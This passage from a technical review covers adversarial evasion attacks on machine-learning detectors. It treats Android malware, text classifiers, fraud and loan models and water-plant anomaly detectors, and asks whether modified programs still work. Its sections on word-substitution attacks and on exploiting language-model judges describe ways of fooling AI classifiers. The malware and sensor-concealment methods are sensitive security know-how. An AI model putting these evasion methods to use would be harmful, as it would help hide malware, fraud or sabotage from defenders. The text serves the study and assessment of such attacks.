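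| | Supported addition to feature 3 | Addition to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Feature 3 | +1 | 0 |
| Effect on the score | +1 | −1 |

The bottom row comes from multiplying each entry in a column by the weight of its feature and adding up the results. In matrix notation it is wᵀE, the gradient of the score with respect to the transformations. An attacker who has this row can see that the addition to feature 3 is useless. If the detector is not linear, the attacker can apply a few transformations, recompute the gradient for the modified program and repeat.

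Scano and colleagues built such a matrix for Drebin, an Android malware detector whose features record whether an app contains particular items, such as permissions or web addresses. Simple text matching was enough to identify the features each transformation changed. *PAD* (2023) reports that side effects did not notably weaken attacks in preliminary experiments on a refined version of Drebin's features.

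This is good evidence that side effects in software can sometimes be predicted. But Drebin is a favourable case because each of its features corresponds to a named item that a researcher can look for. A feature such as the average length of all the text strings in a file depends on everything else in the file, so a fixed matrix of +1s and −1s could not describe it.

### When a feature-space attack implies a real one

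Feature-space attacks are much easier to run than real ones, so it would be useful to know what we can conclude from them. Cortellazzi and colleagues address this question with two theorems.

The first gives a necessary condition. If some valid transformation T makes an object evade the model, then some feature change δ that obeys the feature rules Ω also evades the model. To prove this, let δ be the total change in features that T causes, side effects included. T satisfies all the constraints in Γ, and any change that satisfies Γ also satisfies Ω, so δ is a successful feature-space attack.

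Defenders can use the theorem to rule out attacks without building real objects. If they can show that no change allowed by Ω evades the model, then no real object within the attacker's reach evades it either. Failing to find a change that evades the model is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed one.

The proof holds only if Ω allows every change that an attacker can really make. Suppose researchers test the three-feature detector with an L∞ limit of 0.5. The program's score can then fall by at most 0.5 × 6 = 3, to 1, so no feature-space attack exists under this limit. This result doesn't show that the program cannot evade the detector, because four additions to feature 2 produce a working program that does. The limit excludes this attack because it changes a feature by 4.

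Any cap that does not reflect a real limit on the attacker can break the theorem in this way. Cortellazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier attack on Android malware detectors for changing at most 20 features, because nothing in the problem space imposes that limit. Counting features is especially misleading in software, because one added piece of code can change many features at once. Cortellazzi and colleagues also tested a hardened version of Drebin that spreads its weights evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features to evade it. The attacker did have to change more, but the modified apps were similar in size and other general statistics to those that had evaded the ordinary version, so the number of changed features overstated the attacker's work.

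The theorem still holds when the rules are too loose, but a successful feature-space attack is then less informative. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) restricts its attacks to traffic features that an attacker can control. The paper acknowledges that they may still produce fractional packet counts, totals that contradict averages, or traffic that no longer does any harm. Its success rates may therefore be too high, as plain PGD's success rate was on the loan applications. Rules that are too strict make a detector look stronger than it is, which is the worse mistake for anyone who relies on the detector.

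The other theorem gives a sufficient condition. A real attack exists if a feature-space attack exists and if, in addition, the attacker can realise every permitted change exactly:

for every δ that satisfies Ω, there is a valid T with φ(T(z)) = x + δ

Digital photographs come close to meeting this condition, since an attacker can set each pixel separately. An attack through a physical object does not come close, because the attacker cannot freely choose the pixels the model receives. Cortellazzi and colleagues discuss an attack on face recognition in which the attacker wears printed spectacle frames. The printer must be able to reproduce the colours, and the pattern has to work when the wearer's head turns.

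The sufficient condition is much stronger than an attacker needs, because one evasive change that the attacker can realise is enough, even if every other change is impossible. In the worked example, the condition fails for feature 3 because of the supporting part, but the attack through feature 2 still succeeds. As a corollary, an ordinary feature-space attack will carry over to a real object if it is confined to features that the attacker can set freely and without side effects. The attacker then loses any opportunities that the other features might have offered.

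### Two ways to search

Even when an evasive object exists, the attacker still has to find it. In one approach, led by gradients, the attacker works out which features to change and then looks for transformations that change them in roughly that way. The Android attack that accompanied the 2020 account selected pieces of harmless apps to add to a malicious one. To estimate the side effects, the researchers first put each piece into an almost empty app and recorded the features that appeared. They reported that every app their tools could process evaded the detector. But Scano and colleagues re-tested the attack in 2026 and found that it often broke the apps.

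A gradient gives the attacker a direction in which to change the features, which saves many trials. Computing it requires knowledge of the model or of a substitute, and following it may not help. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues explain that valid programs occupy only part of the feature space, so a gradient step often ends at a point that corresponds to no program. Moving from there to the nearest valid program may undo the gain, as happened with feature 3.

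The alternative is trial and error in the problem space. The attacker starts with a working object, applies a transformation known to be valid, checks the score and continues from the more promising results. Every candidate is a real object, so its score includes any side effects. Quiring and colleagues did this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that spends more of its trials on sequences of moves that have gone well so far. They needed only the model's output scores. On code by 204 programmers, the accuracy of two methods for identifying a program's author fell from over 88% to 1%.

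The drawback is the number of possible sequences. In *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) give the example of a detector for automated Twitter accounts that uses two features, the account's age in days and its number of replies. Each step raises or lowers one feature by 1, so there are four choices at every step and 4³⁰ possible sequences of 30 steps. Checking them all at a nanosecond each would take 36 years.

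That figure greatly overstates the difficulty of the example, because most of the sequences lead to the same accounts. If each feature can move by up to 30 in either direction, there are only 61 × 61 = 3,721 different accounts to check. But the number of combinations can be that large when there are more ways to change an object. Sixty independent transformations, each of which the attacker can apply or leave out, give 2⁶⁰ combinations, which equals 4³⁰. Running a program to see whether it still works also takes far longer than a nanosecond.

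Kulynych and colleagues reduce the work of searching by using the feature space as a guide. They draw the possible objects as points in a graph and the transformations as links between them, each labelled with the effort it takes. For every object, they calculate a lower bound on the effort needed to evade the model from there, assuming the attacker can change the features freely. If effort is measured as the total change in the features, the program that scores 4 needs a change of at least 4/3, since no feature moves the score by more than 3 per unit. The true minimum is 4, because the attacker cannot lower feature 1 and must make four additions to feature 2.

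The search always continues from the object with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. Since the estimate is never too high, the first evasive object the search selects has the lowest cost. As with the necessary condition, a looser version of the problem supports a safe conclusion about the real one. The guarantee covers only the transformations in the graph, so an attacker who thinks of another may find an evasive object with a lower cost.

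*Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) points out that a detector may correctly flag every working variant of a program, in which case no search for an evasive one can succeed. Even when evasive variants exist, no fixed number of trials is enough to find one for every program and every detector. A failed trial-and-error search is therefore as ambiguous here as it is with language models, because the search may have been too short or there may have been nothing to find.

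Both approaches require specialist work to supply the valid transformations. *CaFA* (2025) gives this as a reason for continuing to study attacks in the feature space. Transformations for Windows programs are useless for bank transactions, so researchers have to develop a new set for each new kind of data.

### The same constraints on text

Text also has a problem space, although its features are closer to the text itself than a program's features are to the program. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a film review that advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. A model correctly classified the review as negative, but classified it as positive when "film" became "films".

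The available transformation here is to replace a word with a similar one. Cortellazzi and colleagues list such attacks as having no side-effect features, because only the chosen word changes. That holds if the text doesn't have to stay grammatical. If the sentence had begun "The film is", the attacker would have had to change the verb as well, and the new verb might have raised or lowered the score.

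When a change preserves a text's semantics, a reader would usually still give it the same label, but not always. Morris and colleagues imagine a model that separates modern English from Shakespearean English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The tests in Υ therefore have to fit the task.

Morris and colleagues examined two attacks that replace words with synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, and asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70. The researchers had proposed a minimum of 4, the point at which people agree that the meaning is the same.

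Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested nine word-replacement attacks with 378 participants. The participants gave 71.9% of the altered reviews their original label, positive or negative. They also disagreed with the labels of 11.2% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks themselves probably account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement.

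Participants judged that a computer had altered 60.3% of the modified reviews. They knew some of the texts were altered, so an ordinary reader would probably notice fewer. Morris and colleagues add that what counts as plausible depends on the setting, since a sentence that seems natural in a young child's homework may look suspicious in an academic paper.

Preprocessing rules out some of the simplest attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out attacks that misspell words, partly because a spell checker can reverse them.

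An attack's measured success depends heavily on its constraints. Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search method but tightened its limits on changes of meaning and added a grammar checker, and its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. TextFooler had originally appeared stronger than GeneticAttack because its constraints allowed worse sentences. When both attacks had to meet the same constraints, GeneticAttack had the better search method.

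## Testing whether function and meaning survive

A researcher who reports that a modified program "still works" may mean that it is well formed enough for the operating system to install, that it runs without crashing, or that it behaves as it did before the change. Whether the program would look normal to a person inspecting it is a separate question.

A program can run only if the system accepts it, and it can behave as before only if it runs. Whether it looks normal is independent of these conditions. A program may look ordinary to an analyst but crash immediately, or it may steal passwords reliably despite being full of obvious junk.

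Studies sometimes offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019), which Cortellazzi and colleagues extended, compares eleven attacks from different fields. As evidence of plausibility, it lists that a reader can still open the files from one PDF attack, and that the function calls added in an attack on Windows detectors raise no errors. Both facts suggest that the files are well formed and run, but neither is evidence of how they look to a person. For the attack on models that identify programmers, the paper lists a survey of developers, which does provide evidence of human judgment.

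### Why researchers have to rely on tests

No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a program Q that runs P silently and prints "done" if P finishes, and a program R that runs forever and prints nothing. Q and R behave alike exactly when P never finishes, so the procedure could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

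The proof rules out a checker that works for every pair of programs, but people can still prove that a particular change is harmless. Pierazzi and colleagues used this kind of argument for their attack on Android malware detectors. The code they added to each malicious app was meant never to run, so they reasoned that the app's behaviour could not change. They also installed and started the modified apps on an emulator, software that imitates a phone, to check quickly that nothing was fundamentally broken. They called this a smoke test and acknowledged that it could not explore every path through an app.

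An argument that an attack's design preserves function or meaning does not rule out bugs in its implementation. Tests can find such bugs but cannot prove that none remain.

### The 2026 re-test

Scano and colleagues reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android malware detectors and found that no study had compared detailed records of what the original and modified apps did when they ran. They then made this comparison for three of those attacks and for their own, DroidBreaker.

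For each attack, they took up to 100 modified apps and checked whether each could be rebuilt and installed. They then ran a random sample of 50 apps for four minutes each and searched the phone's log for fatal errors. Finally, they recorded each app's calls to selected Android functions, such as those for storing data or using the network. A modified app passed this last test if it called every monitored function that the original had called.

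They used a real phone because some malware detects emulators and behaves differently on them. A program went through the screens of both versions in the same order, so that differences in the records would not come from different taps.

| Attack | Installed | No fatal errors | Original's calls reappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 attack, as released | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 2020 attack, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
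| 2020 attack, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE (2020) | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero (2023) | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker (2026) | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The "2020 attack" is the one Pierazzi and colleagues published that year. As released, it produced only four installable apps from 100 attempts, and none of them ran. Scano and colleagues found that its software was sensitive to the versions of the tools around it, so the failures may be partly due to the code's age, and the repaired version is a fairer test of the idea.

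For the repaired attack's last result, Scano and colleagues report 32 of the 50 apps passing in their table but 38 in their text. Their counts for the other attacks agree between table and text, and nothing else in the paper settles which figure is right. The pass rate is therefore either 64% or 76%, and either 18 or 12 apps that had installed and run without errors no longer made all of the original's calls. Scano and colleagues explain that the additions still influenced which parts of the original code ran, even though the attack had not edited that code. If the test judged the apps correctly, the argument that behaviour could not change was wrong for at least 12 of the 50.

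The test may have misjudged some apps, as the four DroidBreaker failures show. Two of those apps broke even when the researchers took them apart and rebuilt them without changes. For the other two, the monitoring software could not record all the calls, so the apps may have worked. Some of the earlier attacks' failures could have similar causes.

The ADE result needs more caution. Scano and colleagues could not get ADE to produce working files from their own collection, so they tested modified apps that its creators had released, which started from different malware. The sample was also small, with 8 passes out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 29%. Even 29% would be a poor result, although all 100 ADE apps had passed the installation test.

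### What this does to published success rates

An attack succeeds only if the modified program both evades the detector and still functions:

share of attempts that succeed = share that evade × share of those that still function

If 90% of samples evade detection and 16% of those still function, 14.4% of attempts succeed (0.90 × 0.16). A study that checked only whether the files could be installed would have reported a 90% success rate.

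The second factor has to be measured on the samples that evaded. Suppose instead that 16% of all the modified programs function, and nobody knows which ones. Out of 100 programs, 90 evade and 16 work. If the 10 that failed to evade all work, only 6 programs do both. If none of those 10 work, 16 programs do both. The true figure could be anywhere from 6% to 16%. The low end is plausible because heavier changes may be more likely both to fool a detector and to break a program.

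Scano and colleagues estimate corrected rates by multiplying each attack's evasion rate by its average functional rate. AdvDroidZero's best result against the Drebin detector falls from 84% to just under 50%, while DroidBreaker's falls from 94% to 86%. The correction for AdvDroidZero may be too small. Only 66 of its 100 modified apps installed, yet 42 of the 50 in the next test ran without fatal errors, so those 50 were presumably drawn from the apps that had installed. In that case, only 37% of its modified apps worked (0.66 × 0.56).

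A success rate can also omit failures that occur before anyone runs the modified app. Pierazzi and colleagues reported a 100% evasion rate, but they excluded apps for which their software failed during modification. They regarded these failures as faults of a research prototype. Excluding them is reasonable when testing whether the detector has a weakness, but it means that 100% is not the share of malicious apps that an attacker could have converted.

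An attacker can test each modified program privately and discard those that don't work, so a broken program doesn't necessarily mean the attack has failed. At a success rate of 14.4% per attempt, an attacker would need about seven attempts on average to get one working, evasive program, if the attempts were independent. They often won't be, since an app that breaks whenever anyone rebuilds it will fail every time. The corrected rate is therefore a better guide to how much effort an attack takes than to whether a determined attacker will eventually succeed.

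### What a comparison of calls can miss

The third test is much stricter than checking for crashes, but it looks for missing calls, so it doesn't detect most new behaviour. An app that did everything the original did and also drained the battery could pass.

The test also checks only that each monitored function appears in the record. Suppose the original app sends a stolen address book to the attacker's server, and the modified one sends an empty file to the wrong server. Both call the same networking function, so they match, although the second is useless to the attacker. The record also omits anything an app does without calling a monitored function.

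Four minutes is short for malware that waits for a particular date, an incoming text message or an instruction from its owner. If the event never comes, neither version does any harm, and the two match only because the harmful behaviour was never tested. A researcher who knows what a piece of malware is meant to do can supply the event and look for the result. Pierazzi and colleagues describe a PDF attack that was tested more directly like this, by checking in an isolated environment that the malicious network activity still took place.

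A test can also wrongly flag a modified app as broken. An app that loads different advertisements each time may make different calls on two runs of the same file. Running each original twice would show how often this happens, and therefore how many failures to expect from a modification that doesn't affect behavior.

### Does anyone inspect the program?

The two groups disagree about whether an attack must also look plausible and survive preprocessing, the defender's clean-up of the input. Pierazzi and colleagues require both, partly because an attack that relies on fragile features will stop working when somebody improves the detector. They considered their apps plausible by design because nearly all the added code came from real apps. They also compared the apps' size and other general statistics with those of harmless apps. Most of their apps fell within the usual range, but the researchers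 called this only a qualitative check.

Scano and colleagues say that modified apps should not be strictly required to look normal to a person or to survive clean-up. They note that nobody had asked analysts whether apps modified in this way look normal, and that fooling a detector is a different goal from fooling a person. They also write that no machine-learning malware detector yet performs the supposedly trivial clean-up steps that would defeat these attacks. Finding code that never runs is in fact hard, for the same reason that comparing programs is. A line of code placed after program P runs only if P finishes, and no general procedure can determine whether P finishes.

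The disagreement about clean-up is easy to settle for any particular detector. If the detector cleans its inputs, researchers can attack the whole system, including the clean-up, and see whether the modified app still gets through. If the detector doesn't clean its inputs, testing whether an attack survives clean-up tells us about a possible future defence. Scano and colleagues submitted their apps to a public service that runs about 70 commercial scanners. On average, 27% of the scanners flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the modified ones. In a control that changed each file's fingerprint but not its code, the figure fell from 27% to 22%, so most of the drop came from the attack itself, which was not undone by any clean-up the scanners perform.

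Whether a modified app seems plausible depends on who inspects it. A phone's owner sees an app's icon and screens but not its code. A security company's analysts can read the code, but only for the apps that reach them, such as those a detector is uncertain about. If 2% of evasive apps reach an analyst who recognises 90% of those, inspection stops 1.8% of the attacks. An equally skilled expert who read every submission to an app store would stop 90%.

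Scano and colleagues are therefore right that attacks don't always need to be plausible to succeed, but their evasion rates don't apply where people review the code. Measuring plausibility and reporting it separately would be more useful than assuming it or dropping it. Dyrmishi and colleagues take a similar view of text, saying that the right criteria depend on the use and the threat. Morris and colleagues add that readers of an illegally distributed document, like viewers of a pirated boxing match, don't mind that somebody has altered it.

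### When people judge the meaning

A film review's function is to tell readers something. Researchers can't test this by running the review like a program, so they have to ask readers whether an altered review still works.

Morris and colleagues criticise earlier studies for asking people whether two texts were "similar", since they may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. One attack turned praise for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The attack kept most of the sentence but changed the opinion. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by asking directly whether the changes preserved the meaning.

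They also found out which of their constraints made the TextFooler attack fail so much more often, by removing one constraint at a time and repeating the attack on a model that classifies short film reviews.

| Constraints in force | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All | 10.6% |
| All except the grammar check | 11.6% |
| All except similarity of the whole sentence | 28.7% |
| All except similarity of each replaced word | 52.9% |

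Allowing words with more distant meanings made the attack succeed five times as often, while allowing bad grammar made almost no difference. Checking only grammar would have missed the main reason the attack seemed strong.

The tighter constraints also made the changes harder to spot. People shown a mix of altered and unaltered reviews told them apart with 69.2% accuracy for the original attack and 58.8% for the constrained one, compared with 50% for guessing.

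Dyrmishi and colleagues averaged their results over nine attacks, but the attacks differed widely. For two of them, participants gave the altered review its original label, positive or negative, only 55.4% of the time, little better than chance. An attack called IGA usually preserved the review's verdict, and participants gave the original label 87.5% of the time, almost the same as the 88.8% for unaltered reviews. Yet they suspected that a computer had altered 59.1% of IGA's reviews, compared with 21.4% of the unaltered ones.

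Keeping the label is a weaker requirement than keeping the meaning. A review can remain negative while its complaint changes from the acting to the music. This hardly matters if the target model only sorts good reviews from bad. With a false news story, though, the attacker wants readers to believe one particular claim, so the edits must preserve it.

*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry in a contest to fool misinformation detectors without changing what the texts meant. Human scorers found that only 11% of the altered texts preserved the meaning, far fewer than the automatic similarity score had suggested. This is partly because the texts averaged six sentences and the scorers judged each text as a whole. If an attack changes the meaning of one sentence in six, a measure that averages over sentences could still give the text about 0.83, while a person would say that its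 meaning had changed. The person's answer is more relevant when the text makes a false claim, because the altered sentence may be the one that contains the claim.

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, report that automatic measures agreed poorly with human judgement across that contest. For their own attack, they therefore asked two linguists to compare pairs of altered texts and choose which better preserved the meaning and which sounded more natural. The linguists could answer "both" or "neither", but the instructions encouraged them to choose one even when the difference was small. This is a sensible way to rank two attacks, but it is less informative about how often either preserves the meaning, because the better of two altered texts may still have lost it.

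More recent attacks still have this problem. In *LBA* (2026), ten volunteers labelled reviews altered by five attacks, including the paper's new one. On short film reviews, they gave the original label between 62.8% and 70.4% of the time. On long reviews altered by the new attack, they gave it 90.6% of the time, perhaps because a long review has more unaltered words that show the verdict. *LBA* concludes that the new attack preserves the original meaning, but on short reviews the volunteers disagreed with the original label in about three cases out of ten. Some of that disagreement would have occurred without any attack, as it did in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

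### Language models as judges

Asking people is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model to check whether a text has kept its meaning. *LBA* also used GPT-4o, which gave between 60.6% and 66.2% of the altered short reviews their original label. That is close to the volunteers' results, although the texts GPT-4o labelled came from attacks that were allowed fewer queries. When the model's label differs from the original, the attack may have changed the meaning, or the altered text may have misled the language model as well as the attack's target.

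Comparing a model's answers with people's helps to separate the two. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people and a language model judged whether 150 altered texts were equivalent to the originals. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

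A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two judges each answer "same" half the time, they would agree on 50% of cases by chance. Agreeing on 82% would give them a kappa of 0.64. The model's kappa was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other, while the kappa between the two people was 0.634. This suggests the model could replace either person about as well as the other person could.

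High agreement with the intended answer can be misleading, though. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines what happens when a model replaces the people who check sentences in grammar tests. If a model matches the intended labels more often than people do, its answers will not show where people disagree with those labels. The same could happen with altered text if a model's answers reflect what a sentence was supposed to mean rather than how a reader would now understand it.

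A judge's errors also matter more when an attack produces many candidates and keeps those that pass. Suppose 1,000 altered texts fool a detector but only 10 keep their meaning. A judge that accepts 90% of those 10 and 5% of the other 990 will pass 9 texts that keep their meaning and about 50 that don't. About 85% of the apparent successes would be the judge's mistakes, even though it was right about nearly 95% of all the texts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) raises this concern about attacks that try to get harmful answers from language models, where an attack may have a higher success rate only because it is better at exploiting the judge's errors.

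How accurate the judge seems therefore depends on which texts people check. They will find that it is usually right if they check a random sample of all 1,000, but if they check 50 of the texts it accepted, they should expect only about eight to have kept their meaning.

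## Which features can be changed, and at what cost

Even if a change would leave a program working or a message intact, a particular attacker may be unable to make it, or it may cost more than the attack would earn. For the attacker, features fall into four kinds.

| For this attacker, the feature is | Raising it | Lowering it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | impossible | impossible | repayment history in a lender's own files |
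| freely changeable | free | free | hour of a loan appointment |
| changeable in one direction | free | impossible | arrival time of a message the attacker can delay but not send early |
| changeable at a price | costs something | may cost a different amount | number of likes on a bot's posts |

Whether a feature can be changed, and at what cost, depends on the attacker, so it cannot be determined from the data alone. Someone with one new Twitter account can only wait for it to get older. But *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) considers an attacker who buys bot accounts on darknet markets, and that attacker can get an older account by paying for it. Similarly, a loan applicant cannot alter the lender's files, but a dishonest employee of the lender might be able to.

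If defenders know which features an attacker can change, they can stop using them. Kireev and colleagues trained models with all of these features set to zero, so that an attacker confined to them could have no effect. Accuracy barely changed for detecting Twitter bots, going from 77.5% to 77.3%. It fell from 75.5% to 68.5% for payment fraud, and from 68.0% to 55.6% for predicting whether borrowers would repay home loans, not far above the 50.1% for guessing. In the loan data, the researchers had assumed that an applicant could change 28 of the 33 features, which left the model only five. The protection fails if an attacker finds a way to alter a feature that the defender thought was fixed.

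### A fixed set or a limit on the number

An attacker who has broken into two particular sensors controls only those two. Researchers often test a different attacker, who has an L0 limit of 2 and can therefore choose the best two features to change.

The three-feature detector has weights 3, −1 and −2, and the attacker's input scores 4. Suppose each feature can move by at most 1. An attacker who controls features 1 and 3 can lower the score by 3 + 2 = 5, to −1, which evades detection. An attacker who controls features 2 and 3 can lower it by only 1 + 2 = 3, to 1, and the detector still flags the input. If C is the set of features the attacker controls, the general rule for a linear detector is

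largest reduction = ε × (sum of |wᵢ| over the features i in C)

An attacker who can choose any k features picks the k with the largest weights. If that attack fails, so does an attack limited to any fixed set of k features. Some of these sets may be harmless even when the best choice succeeds, as features 2 and 3 are here.

The direction in which the attacker can change a feature also matters. If the attacker can raise feature 1 but not lower it, controlling it is useless, because raising it makes the input look more suspicious. Controlling features 1 and 3 then lowers the score by only 2 points, so they are a worse pair to control than features 2 and 3.

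### What the attacker pays and gains

In this example, the limit of 1 no longer applies and each change has a price. For each unit of change, lowering feature 1 costs $60, raising feature 2 costs $2 and raising feature 3 costs $10. The attacker needs to lower the score by 4 points.

| Change | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower feature 1 | 4/3 | $80 |
| Raise feature 3 | 2 | $20 |
| Raise feature 2 | 4 | $8 |

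In this example, larger changes cost less. When a detector is linear and each feature has a fixed price per unit, the attacker should look for the lowest price per point of score. That is $2 for feature 2, compared with $5 for feature 3 and $20 for feature 1.

Early research on adversarial machine learning already looked for the cheapest evasive input. According to Kireev and colleagues, most researchers dropped costs in favour of norms after the discovery of adversarial examples for image models. Their own version keeps the usual optimisation problem but replaces the limit on distance with a limit on spending:

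c(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here c is the cost of turning the original record x into x′, and ε is the attacker's budget, which can be in dollars. Raising a feature and lowering it can have different costs, and the cost of changing several features is the sum of their costs. All four kinds of feature fit into this scheme. A fixed feature has an infinite cost, a freely changeable one has a cost of zero, and a feature that can move in only one direction has an infinite cost in the other.

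A budget describes what an attacker can afford, but not whether the attack is worth making. Kireev and colleagues therefore define the attack's utility as the gain g from success minus the cost, and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if the utility reaches some margin τ:

g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

If success is worth $15 to the attacker in the example above, raising feature 2 leaves a profit of $7, while raising feature 3 loses $5. If success is worth $5, the attacker can still evade the detector, but not at a profit.

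Rearranging the inequality gives c ≤ g − τ, so the attacker's budget depends on what each input is worth. Suppose evading a fraud detector costs $150 and the attacker wants at least $100 of profit. The attacker would then attempt a fraudulent payment of $2,000 but not one of $200. The attacker may even prefer a large change to the record, since raising the payment from $200 to $2,000 raises the gain.

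Kireev and colleagues attacked a neural network that detects payment fraud and found evasive versions of nearly all the test transactions, with an average profit of $125. Their search repeatedly chose the change that improved the score most per dollar. Attacks on simpler linear models had success rates at least 50 percentage points lower, but those models classified only 62% of ordinary transactions correctly. The profits depend on prices that the researchers had to estimate, so the results are better evidence that attacks can be profitable than of how large the profits would be.

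A defence can work less well if it ignores differences in how much attackers stand to gain. The researchers trained some models on the home loan data to withstand attackers who had the same budget for every applicant. These models gave little protection against attackers who spent more when they stood to gain more, and one let them profit more than an undefended model did. Training with budgets that varied with the gain reduced the profits of both types of attacker.

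A defender rarely knows what an attacker pays to change a feature, but can safely estimate low, because a model that withstands attackers at the estimated prices also withstands anyone with the same budget who pays more. Low estimates may lead the defender to give up more accuracy than necessary. They also stop being safe if a price falls below the estimate after the defender tests the model, for instance because stolen accounts become easier to buy.

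Later work doesn't always use "cost" in this sense. In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) formalize a similar trade-off between cost and utility, with fixed features as a constraint. But in their own attack, the cost of changing a feature rises with its influence on the model's output. In the three-feature detector, feature 1 would therefore have the highest cost even if the attacker could change it for nothing. They report success rates above 90%, but a defender can't infer from these what the attacks would cost to carry out.

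### Hiding an attack on a water plant

Attacks on sensors are often limited mainly by which readings the attacker can reach. Suppose someone has tampered with a pump in a water plant and wants to keep the operators from noticing. A detector trained on normal operation calculates what the sensors should show and raises an alarm if the actual readings differ too much from that. The attacker can intercept and replace some of the readings on their way to the detector, but can't change the others.

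In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) tested both of the limits described above. In some tests the attacker could choose which sensors to control. In others the attacker had taken over one programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer, and controlled only the sensors connected to it.

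One study compared three ways of choosing the false readings. A replay attack reuses readings recorded on an earlier, normal day. In a white-box attack, the attacker repeatedly picks the sensor with the largest residual and tries other values from that sensor's normal range. In the third method, which needs no access to the detector, the attacker trains a separate neural network on normal readings and uses it to make abnormal readings look normal.

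The table shows the detector's recall on data from WADI, a real test plant. Recall is the share of time steps during attacks that the detector flagged, and it was 0.68 without any false readings.

| Sensors controlled | Replay | White-box | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 30, chosen | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 4, chosen | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Those on one controller | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

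Replaying old readings from 30 sensors made the attack easier to detect than leaving the readings alone. For example, if an attacker replays yesterday's steady tank level while an untouched flow meter shows water pouring out of the tank, each reading is normal but the two are inconsistent. Replaying every sensor's readings avoids this problem because yesterday's readings are consistent with one another.

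Replaying only some of the sensors is an unreliable way to evade detection. In Erba and colleagues' simulated water network with 43 sensors, replaying 25 of them raised the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0.94. On their other dataset, WADI, replaying 70 of the 82 sensors (85%) lowered recall to 0.55, and replaying four well-chosen sensors lowered it to 0.44. They conclude that replay backfires unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings, which roughly fits the simulated network but is too strong for WADI.

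The attacker's trained network did better when it could change four sensors than when it could change all 82, although an attacker who controls 82 can leave 78 unchanged. The detector's higher recall in the 82-sensor case therefore reflects a weakness in the attack method, and a better attack with the same access might reduce recall more.

The result for four sensors is close to a best case for the attacker. The researchers ran the attack without limits, noted which sensors it changed most often, and then allowed it to change only those. Many of the roughly 1.7 million other ways to choose four sensors from 82 would probably be less useful. The attack through one controller is more realistic, because the wiring determines which sensors the attacker can change. It happened to work just as well in WADI, where recall was 0.12, but in the simulated network recall was 0.34.

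Even a recall of 0.12 might not be low enough for the attacker, because a single alarm could alert the operators. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, set the stricter goal of preventing any alarm throughout an attack. They used data from a small water treatment plant and a detector that predicted each reading from earlier ones.

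They limited how many sensors an attacker could alter, rather than how many readings. If a sensor reports once a second, altering it for ten minutes changes 600 readings, which would look like a huge attack if each reading counted as a separate feature. But an attacker who has taken over the sensor's connection can change the 600th reading as easily as the first.

| | 12 sensors with continuous readings | 26 sensors, pumps and valves |
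|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected without false readings | 24 | 29 |
| Of these, attacks hidden | 23 | 27 |
| Average number controlled | 2.87 | 3.74 |

Replay needed an average of 10.26 of the 26 devices and failed to hide six attacks. When the attacker could alter only continuous readings, replay hid only two attacks, because the pump and valve states revealed the replay.

The attacker chose different sensors for different attacks, so the average of 2.87 does not mean that any three sensors are enough. Attacks that had set off alarms at six or more sensors took an average of 5.63 sensors, while the others took 1.4. The search added one sensor at a time and then dropped any that had become unnecessary, so it may have missed smaller sets that would have worked.

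The attacker also had full knowledge of the detector and an accurate model of how the plant would behave. When Zizzo and colleagues trained a new detector in the same way and tried the same false readings on it, 18 of the 23 successful attacks on continuous readings still worked, as did 15 of the 27 on the mixed devices.

Adding up weights would not have predicted these results. One attack, meant to drain a tank, set off alarms at four sensors, and the attacker silenced all four by altering a single level sensor's readings. The detector used those readings to predict the other sensors' values, so changing them also changed what it expected from the other sensors. This connection also makes the search for false readings harder, because each false reading affects the prediction that the next one has to match. A step that reduces the residual for the old readings may therefore increase it for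 the new ones.

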